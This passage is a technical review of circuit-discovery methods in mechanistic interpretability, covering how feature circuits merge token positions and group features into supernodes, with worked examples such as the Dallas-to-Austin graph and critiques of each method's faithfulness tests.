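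Marks and colleagues tested the templated version on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. The easiest prompts are short, such as "The parents". Harder ones put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose "does" over "do". The counterfactual prompt changes whether the subject is singular or plural.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value at that position and scored the result on the same scale as Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, from 0 for a fully ablated model to 1 for the full model. On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. These counts exclude nodes before layer 2, because those mostly respond to particular words, which may not occur in the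 test prompts.

The comparison with neurons isn't quite fair, because the feature circuits include error nodes, which are vectors that nobody has interpreted. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so part of the circuits' high faithfulness depends on error nodes.

To test completeness, they ablated the circuit and measured how well the rest of the model did the task. This is Wang and colleagues' completeness test applied to a single subset, the whole circuit. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error nodes intact, whereas getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds. The result shows that the task depends on these features, but not that the circuit includes everything that contributes, because removing one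 essential step can stop the rest from working.

The circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail, which handles agreement across a relative clause, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, lower than the averages. It contains two routes from the subject to the verb. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. The other also uses features that detect the start of the clause, and attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. The diagram can show this movement because it has separate nodes for the same feature at the subject and at the last token, which a position-free circuit would merge.

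### Expanding a position-free feature

On a prompt with n tokens, a position-free feature node expands to n copies of the feature. Ablating the node means ablating all of them, but most are already zero. If a feature for words about women is active at three tokens of an 80-token biography, setting all 80 copies to zero changes only those three. An attention head, by contrast, normally writes something at every token, so ablating it everywhere changes the model's activations throughout the text.

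Because features are sparse, expanding them to every token position brings in fewer irrelevant copies than expanding heads does, as long as ablation sets activations to zero. Replacing activations with an average would also change the inactive copies. Even with zero ablation, a feature's active copies are kept or removed together, including any with opposite effects on the answer. Error nodes aren't sparse, so one that stands for all positions expands to the entire unexplained remainder at every token.

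Ablating a feature at every token position can be what a researcher wants. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender, and largely did. The researchers found a position-free circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. References to gender can occur anywhere in a biography, and the classifier averages the activations of all its tokens, so there was no reason to ablate the features only at particular positions.

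The faithfulness scores come from the templated agreement prompts, where positions stay separate, so they don't show that a position-free circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues also found thousands of position-free circuits for groups of similar contexts in ordinary text, but they say that evaluating them is an open problem. Some of these circuits contained more than one mechanism. In a group where the next word was "to", for example, the model used one set of features after verbs and adjectives, as in "They were excited to", and another after objects, as in "They asked us to".

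### Grouping positions by type of token

A compromise is to merge only tokens that play the same role. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) does this to study how Gemma-1 2B picks up a task from examples. A typical prompt contains pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", one per line, and the model has to complete the next pair. The 23 tasks include antonyms, translation and naming capitals.

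Each token belongs to one of six types: the opening instruction, the last token of each input, the arrow, the last token of each output, the line break, and everything else. Each node is one feature at one type of token, and its score combines the feature's effects at all tokens of that type. In a prompt with four complete pairs, a node for arrows expands to four copies, one for each arrow. An edge from outputs to arrows can carry information from each output to every later arrow, so it expands to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 connections.

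Unlike a span in Haklay and colleagues' schema, a token type can recur throughout the prompt, so the same circuit works for any number of examples. But the circuit can't distinguish the first arrow from the last, because a feature at the first arrow shares a node with its copies at later arrows, even though the model has not yet seen a complete example of the task at that point.

With zero ablation, circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on new prompts. Like Marks and colleagues, the researchers tested nodes and did not fully ablate individual edges, so the score does not test the connections in the diagram. They searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, partly because the estimated effects matched the measured ones poorly in early layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may come from the quality of the autoencoders, the difficulty of the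 tasks or the grouping itself. Grouping could cause errors because the estimate adds up the effects of separate copies, whereas the measurement disables all the copies at once and so includes their interactions.

The circuits were mostly specific to their tasks. Ablating enough nodes to reduce faithfulness on one task to 0.3 left performance on other tasks mostly intact, except on closely related ones such as translation into different languages.

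Two kinds of feature stood out. Task-detection features activate when a pair fits a task, with 97% of their total activation on outputs. Task-execution features activate just before the model has to perform the task, with 90% on arrows. Ablating a task's main detection feature substantially reduced the activation of its execution feature for all but two tasks. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so the drop came from the information the attention heads moved, not from a change in where they attended.

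Grouping by token type probably changes the nodes for these features very little. If nearly all of a feature's activation falls on one type, a position-free node contains almost the same active copies as the node for that type. Grouping matters more for a feature that is active on both inputs and outputs and does something different at each.

### Tracing features in an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, combine positions at a later stage. They study diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], takes four steps and processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, with attention passing information between the two.

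Transcoders replace the model's MLP blocks. They resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input, which makes it possible to trace a feature through the block. An attribution graph then shows how earlier features contribute to one target feature, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, in one image patch at one denoising step.

To make the contributions add up exactly, Mazur and colleagues keep the attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation at their values for that image. They also keep the set of active features fixed and include the transcoders' errors as separate nodes. Everything between the features is then linear, and a feature at position p contributes

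A<sub>p</sub> = z<sub>p</sub>w<sub>p</sub>,

where z<sub>p</sub> is its activation and w<sub>p</sub> is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the target. They build the graph as follows:

1. Run one backward pass from the target to get the contribution of every active feature at every position. Keep each source with an absolute score of at least 0.001.
2. Rank these sources by the size of their effects and the influence of the nodes they feed. Take the top 50 and compute their incoming edges in the same way.
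3. Repeat until the search has used 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 chip.
4. Move the contributions of features that the search has found but not traced further into error nodes.
5. Add up each feature's contributions over positions, Ā = Σ<sub>p</sub> A<sub>p</sub>, and merge its copies into one node.
6. Remove nodes and edges with little influence on the target.

The table gives the median size of the graphs at each stage.

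| Stage | Nodes, image target | Edges, image target | Nodes, text target | Edges, text target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate positions | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| Positions summed | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

Most of the nodes merged by summing over token positions are error and input nodes, which occur at many positions. Step 4 keeps at most 1,000 feature nodes, so there are fewer of them to merge.

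### Why the sum comes last

Suppose a target has three possible sources, and the search can trace only two nodes further back.

| Source | Score at position 3 | Score at position 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Q | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| R | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |

If the search summed over positions first, P would have a score of zero and fall below the threshold, so the search would trace Q and R but not P. If P had no other route to the target, the search would never find it, or anything that affects the target only through P. When positions are kept separate, the two copies of P have the largest absolute scores, so the search traces both and finds their inputs. Mazur and colleagues build the graph before summing because of this risk of losing sources.

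However, the order protects P only during the search. Pruning uses the summed edges, and P's edge to the target sums to zero, so pruning removes P unless it also influences the target through another feature.

Building the circuit before summing over positions is more useful when the scores only partly cancel. If P had scores of +5 and −4, summing first would give it a score of 1, behind Q and tied with R, and the search might run out of passes before reaching it. If the positions are kept separate, the search still traces both copies of P first. The final edge then has a score of 1, which may be enough to keep P and its inputs after pruning.

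### What the activation map restores

Each merged node keeps an activation map, which records the positions where the feature is active and how strongly. In one example, Mazur and colleagues traced a feature for red regions on the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right" and on a second prompt with the two objects swapped. The first graph included three features for "left", and the second included three for "right". In the maps, these features were active on the words for the red object and its location, so the location in each graph matched that of the red object.

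A researcher can't recover the signed effect at each position from the activation map. Suppose feature P has an activation of 2 at position 3, where each unit adds 2.5 to the target, and an activation of 1 at position 9, where each unit subtracts 5. The effects are +5 and −5, but the map contains only the activations, 2 and 1. Because activations are never negative, the map doesn't show that the two effects have opposite signs. The map can also include positions where P is active but has no effect on this target. Recovering the signed effects requires the graph from before the sum or another backward pass.

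Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that summing can hide cancellation but don't think this was the main limitation for the targets they studied. They don't report how much of the attribution cancels. Their check on the total contribution can't detect cancellation, because contributions of +5 and −5 sum to zero both before and after the merge. Applying Kramár and colleagues' cancellation ratio to positions would measure it directly.

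### Testing the graph

The most direct test of these graphs keeps token positions separate. For each of 86 targets, Mazur and colleagues ablated the 30 most influential feature nodes one at a time in the original model and measured how much the others changed. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. The test compares absolute values, so it doesn't check whether the graph has the right signs, and it doesn't cover the merged graph.

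The features also leave part of each target unexplained. In the pruned graphs for image targets, features account for an average of 46% of the quantity that the graph breaks down, and error nodes account for 30%. For text targets, features account for 84%.

The researchers come closer to testing the merged nodes when they alter the generated images, because they change a feature at every position. In one experiment, they tried to override the model's tendency to give objects their usual colour, such as drawing a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. They changed the feature for red regions and three companion features, and repeated the test on 240 images for each way of choosing the companions.

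| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Changing features chosen from the graph was better at producing the requested colour than changing features that are often active together, but the difference is not statistically significant. It did destroy fewer objects. The intervention multiplied each activation by −80, which goes far beyond removing the feature. The experiment therefore shows that the graph can be used to find useful features to change, but not that its merged circuit reproduces how the model normally chooses colours.

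### Choosing coarse groups first

Some searches decide which groups of features to keep before examining the features individually. Hierarchical Attribution Graph Decomposition, described in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026), computes scores between transcoder features, combines them across positions, and clusters closely connected features into supernodes. It repeats the clustering to form larger groups. A trained network then predicts which supernodes belong to the circuit, and the search breaks only those down into individual features.

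Searching over supernodes saves time because rejecting one also rules out everything inside it. But a wrong rejection is hard to correct, since the search then skips the features in that group. P's contributions of +5 and −5 would also cancel before the clustering began. Expanding a selected supernode recovers its features, but not their effects at separate positions. The method also leaves out attention, so its circuits can't show how information moves between tokens.

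Uddin and colleagues report results for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their experiments are too poorly documented to support a comparison. They don't provide the code, the prompts or the full models' accuracies. They also say that removing the hierarchy eliminates the method's speed advantage, but their table lists the version without the hierarchy as taking 0.3 times as long.

A coarse-first search could reduce the risk of cancellation by ranking groups on the sum of their absolute effects at separate positions. P would then contribute 10 instead of zero. Some groups would rank highly because of many small or opposing effects. The search would waste time breaking them down, but it could discard them afterwards.

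## Groups of features in attribution graphs

Uddin and colleagues cluster features to speed up a search, but researchers also group features after a search to make the finished graph readable, as Anthropic did in two companion papers of March 2025. The graphs in those papers keep every token position separate, and lose detail later, when researchers merge features that seem to mean the same thing into supernodes. To test a supernode, researchers expand it into its members and decide how to change each one.

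### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. It differs from the transcoders that Mazur and colleagues used in that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> x<sup>ℓ</sup>) and ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>ℓ′≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>ℓ′→ℓ</sup> a<sup>ℓ′</sup>.

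Here x<sup>ℓ</sup> is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a<sup>ℓ</sup> holds the feature activations, and ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. About a hundred features are active at each token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks changes the model considerably. On prompts that an 18-layer test model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the largest transcoder reproduced the model's most likely next token only 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which includes the transcoder's errors and freezes attention and normalisation, as in Mazur and colleagues' graphs. Its output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt, but it may produce that output by a different mechanism, and the difference would show only when something in the computation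 is changed.

The attribution graph of this local model has a node for each active feature at each token position, as well as nodes for the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The score of an edge from source s to target t, A<sub>s→t</sub>, is again the source's activation multiplied by the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. The scores of a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. Because the local model freezes attention, the graph shows what the heads carried from one token to another but not why they attended to the source token.

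The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped related nodes by hand.

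The resulting diagram has two main routes. In one, a "Dallas" supernode activates a "Texas" supernode, which promotes "say Austin". In the other, "capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model computes the state as an intermediate step, alongside a shortcut that skips it. They describe such diagrams as highly simplified and partly subjective, and say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

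To test a supernode G, they expand it and steer all its members together:

1. List the features in G and the tokens where they are active.
2. Multiply the activation of every member by the same factor M. Lindsey and colleagues use negative factors, which push the features past zero.
3. Work out what the graph predicts. The direct change in the input of a later feature t is (M − 1) Σ<sub>s∈G</sub> A<sub>s→t</sub>.
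4. Make the change in the original model, and compare the other supernodes and the output with the prediction.

Suppose three "Dallas" features have edges of +3, +2 and −1 to a "Texas" feature, whose other inputs add up to +1. The "Texas" feature's total input is 5. With M = 0, this falls to 1. With M = −1, it falls to −3, which switches the feature off.

The measured effects matched the main arrows. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

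Some of this agreement is guaranteed because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the change can have only the direct effects already in the graph. After that layer, other mechanisms may interfere, or the graph's longer paths may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

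Their swap experiment provides such evidence. They ran a prompt about Oakland and identified its "California" features. When they activated these in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed stronger steering, especially when the new place wasn't a US state.

In a poetry experiment, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the preceding line break. To test whether token position mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at one token position at a time. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break. A supernode label such as "planned words" would not be enough to repeat this experiment, because the group is partly defined by its token position.

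### When a group counts as one variable

"Texas" in the Dallas diagram stands for a set of features inside the model. In the diagram it looks like a single variable that the model can turn up, turn down or replace with "California", but a researcher can turn the set down in many ways. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. In Atticus Geiger and colleagues' 2025 work on the theory, any two settings of the features that give the set the same value must lead to the same prediction.

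Let τ be the rule that computes a group's value from its features' activations. If τ(a) = τ(a′), setting the activations to a or to a′ should have the same effect on every other variable in the diagram. Suppose a group contains two features with activations of 4 and 2, and its value is their sum, 6. The table shows three ways to halve that value and how much each changes a logit.

| New activations | Each unit of either feature adds 1 | The first adds 1 per unit, the second subtracts 0.5 |
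|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 3 and 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −3 | −3 |

In the middle column, the choice doesn't matter, so the group behaves as one variable. In the last column, halving the group has no definite effect. This is the same problem as cancellation between token positions, except that here the opposing effects come from different features.

Lindsey and colleagues' inhibition test scales every feature in a group by the same factor, so it covers only one combination of activations for each value of the group's sum. Setting the whole group to zero has the same limitation when activations can't be negative, because the sum is then zero only if every activation is zero. These tests can show that a group matters and that its effects fit its label, but not whether its members are interchangeable.

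A stricter test would suppress a random half of the group's members and adjust the other half so that the graph predicts the same total effect. If the model's answer changed, the group would be too coarse. Haklay's later research proposes a similar test for components, which checks whether those with the same supposed role can replace each other. The California swap comes closer to such a test than inhibition does, because it changes the state by activating a different set of features. But it uses only one set of features for each new state, at a strength chosen to make the swap work.

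### ADAG

Annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours, so several teams have tried to automate it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by what activates them and how they affect the output. It uses the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, though the method would work with either. A neuron at a given token enters the graph if its estimated contribution to the five highest logits exceeds 0.5% of their sum.

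Researchers who label features usually look at the token where a feature is most active and the words it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues found that this misses much of what a neuron responds to. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles that cover the whole prompt:

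- The input profile gives the share of the neuron's activation m that comes from each token i, calculated as x<sub>i</sub> · ∂m/∂x<sub>i</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is the token's embedding.
- The output profile gives its contribution to each of the top logits y<sub>j</sub>, calculated as m · ∂y<sub>j</sub>/∂m.

For each prompt, ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input profiles, p, and of their output profiles, q. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2pq/(p + q). It then averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons appear. These invented pairs show the difference from an ordinary mean:

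| Pair of neurons | p | q | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger, similar effects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same trigger, mostly unrelated effects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same trigger, opposite effects | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

A high harmonic mean requires both similarities to be high. Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. Steering such neurons together would weaken the effect, because their contributions partly cancel.

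The output similarity also fits the causal-abstraction condition. If all the neurons in a group change the logits in the same proportions, one weighted sum of their activations determines their combined effect on the logits, at least while the gradients stay the same. The input profile accounts for what activates the neurons, since the activations of neurons that respond to different tokens wouldn't rise and fall together when the text changes.

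The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network whose links have the strengths in the similarity matrix S. With D as the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength, ADAG computes

L = I − D<sup>−1/2</sup> S D<sup>−1/2</sup>.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a position in a space where strongly linked neurons lie close together. K-means, a standard clustering method, then groups the neurons by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres.

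Arora and colleagues compared the options on questions about state capitals. The table gives results for 16 clusters and, for opposing pairs, also for 64. Two neurons are an opposing pair if they have opposite signs on every logit. Size variation is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean. The separation score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when neurons are more similar to their own cluster than to other clusters.

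| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters | Size variation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG, harmonic mean | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| ADAG, ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| ADAG, harmonic mean, without normalising L | 1.3% | 11.7% | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 | −0.06 |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 | −0.17 |

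ADAG's advantage over k-means is large, but part of it comes from the scoring. The harmonic mean gives a similarity of zero to the kind of pair that the table counts. The count is also lenient, because a pair that disagrees on four logits out of five isn't counted. A separation of 0.07 means the 16 clusters are barely separated. If L isn't normalised, a few clusters absorb many of the neurons.

For the steering test, Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 64 clusters and set one cluster at a time to zero. With no cluster zeroed, Llama answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Zeroing "not southern capitals" raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%,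 which fits its label. The other 22 clusters they list for this question had less effect. "Austin" stayed above 94% for all but one of them, which lowered it to 87.9%.

The results were less clear on other questions. When the answer was "Sacramento", zeroing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left that answer's probability at 89.1%, only a few points lower than zeroing most other clusters. The state may be represented partly outside that cluster, or other neurons may compensate. When the answer was "Atlanta", the model tended to prefer "Georgia" after a cluster was zeroed, but zeroing "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, at 43.6% to 34.0%.

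These tests support several of the labels, but zeroing a whole cluster tests only one combination of its neurons' activations. The profiles make it more plausible that the neurons in a cluster are interchangeable, but they don't test this. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find clusters that influence whether the model gives harmful medical advice, and they steered the neurons in those clusters at every token position.

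In its last step, ADAG has language models describe each cluster. Another model then uses each description to predict the profiles, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. On eight groups selected by hand, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's descriptions. The automatic scores are the best of twenty attempts, so the comparison slightly favors them.

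### Probe prompting

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (first version November 2025), Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they respond to a few additional prompts. Their experiments use Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes short probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo then record where each feature is most active.

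One feature peaks at "is" in the original prompt, so it could simply detect that word. In the probes, it also peaks at "the" and "as", always just before "capital". The method labels it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign four such roles:

- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes detects that word.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words promotes a nearby content word.
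- A feature with diffuse activity represents a relationship.
- Most of the remaining features represent a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The rules are easy to inspect, but Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs and didn't measure how sensitive the results are to those thresholds. The list of function words is English, and the method failed on a French prompt until they added French ones.

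The main test is an entity swap. To change Indiana into Minnesota, for example, the researchers suppress the Indiana groups with a factor of −2 and amplify the Minnesota groups with a factor of 20. They let attention change in response, so the graph doesn't guarantee the outcome. Each question has three fields, such as city, state and capital, and they try all seven combinations of fields. If a swap fails, they search for a better strength. A swap succeeds if the first piece of the target answer appears anywhere in the model's continuation.

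Random controls use the same number of features from the same layers, but from outside the relevant groups. The table gives success rates. The first two columns use the default strength, and the last two take the best result for each swap.

| Questions | All three fields | Best single choice of fields | Best setting for each swap | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% (state, capital) | 72.8% | 0.7% |
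| Authors of books | 5.6% | 66.7% (book, author) | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 23.5% | 34.1% (company, founder) | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 3.3% | 6.7% (first name) | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups also beat another control, which steers the most influential features in the graph regardless of their labels. The figures for the best setting somewhat favour the labelled groups, which were tried with seven combinations of fields, while the random control had three draws. Even with one fixed combination, the gap is large for all but the paintings. The definition of success is also loose. One painting swap counts as a success even though the probability of the target name, "Claude", peaked at only about 6% and "Georges" remained the more likely answer.

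In three of the four sets, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but without steering the model towards any particular alternative. A drop in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that a group has the right label. The answer that replaces "Austin" matters more, as in Lindsey and colleagues' swap to "Sacramento".

Adding the third field, the city, to the swap lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%, and adding the character on the book questions lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the diagram. If the city determines the state and the state determines the capital, changing the city should make no difference once the state and capital groups already have the target's values. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city features represent what the model reads rather than what it should produce. Steering many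 features at once may also be too strong an intervention, since many of the swaps that failed at the default strength of 20 worked at about 2 or 7. The effect of amplifying a "Texas" group evidently depends on the strength used, and is not always to make the state Texas.

Comparing the automatic groups with human annotation gives more evidence about which features belong in a group. For the Dallas graph, the automatic method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, while the human annotation on the website Neuronpedia has 21 features in five. Birardi and Paulo used both as targets for swaps from the 49 other states. The automatic groups redirected the answer to "Austin" in 40 cases and the human groups in 38, compared with none for random features. Two very different expansions of "Texas" and "Austin" thus worked about equally often, as the causal-abstraction condition requires. But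 the two sets of groups may have succeeded on different states, and each total again counts the best choice of fields.

### Grouping by description

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then forms groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups in a final pass. Its instructions require separate groups for features that represent a concept, features that promote the word for it, and features that suppress it. Processing a graph with 40–80 features costs about five cents.

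The grouping step ignores each feature's layer, token position and edges, so it can group two features with similar descriptions even if they act at different tokens and feed different parts of the graph. ADAG's output profiles would separate many such pairs, but this step can separate them only by their descriptions.

Patel and colleagues compared automatic groups with human groups on 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the group's one member from ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8–83.1% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to identify texts that activate the group's features, the scores were almost equal, at about 82%. People may have grouped features by their role in the graph, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

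On 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Patel and colleagues tested these intermediate groups by intervention. Setting the members' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions the model had got wrong. The rise is useful evidence, since damage alone would be unlikely to improve an answer. But Patel and colleagues didn't compare the groups with random ones of the same size, test the other groups in the graphs, or vary the members separately.

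Patel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows that a group of features can be coherent but explain little about the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude adds numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition graphs from Gemma, which produced 1,885 groups. Only 12 groups had names that referred to a step in the calculation. Most were named after particular symbols, such as "plus sign", or a general category of number. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the model picked out the right group member 87% of the time. A group of features that respond to "4" is easy to recognise, but it may mix features that help compute the last digit with others that estimate the total. Expanding the group would restore both kinds, and steering them together couldn't show which route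 the model uses.
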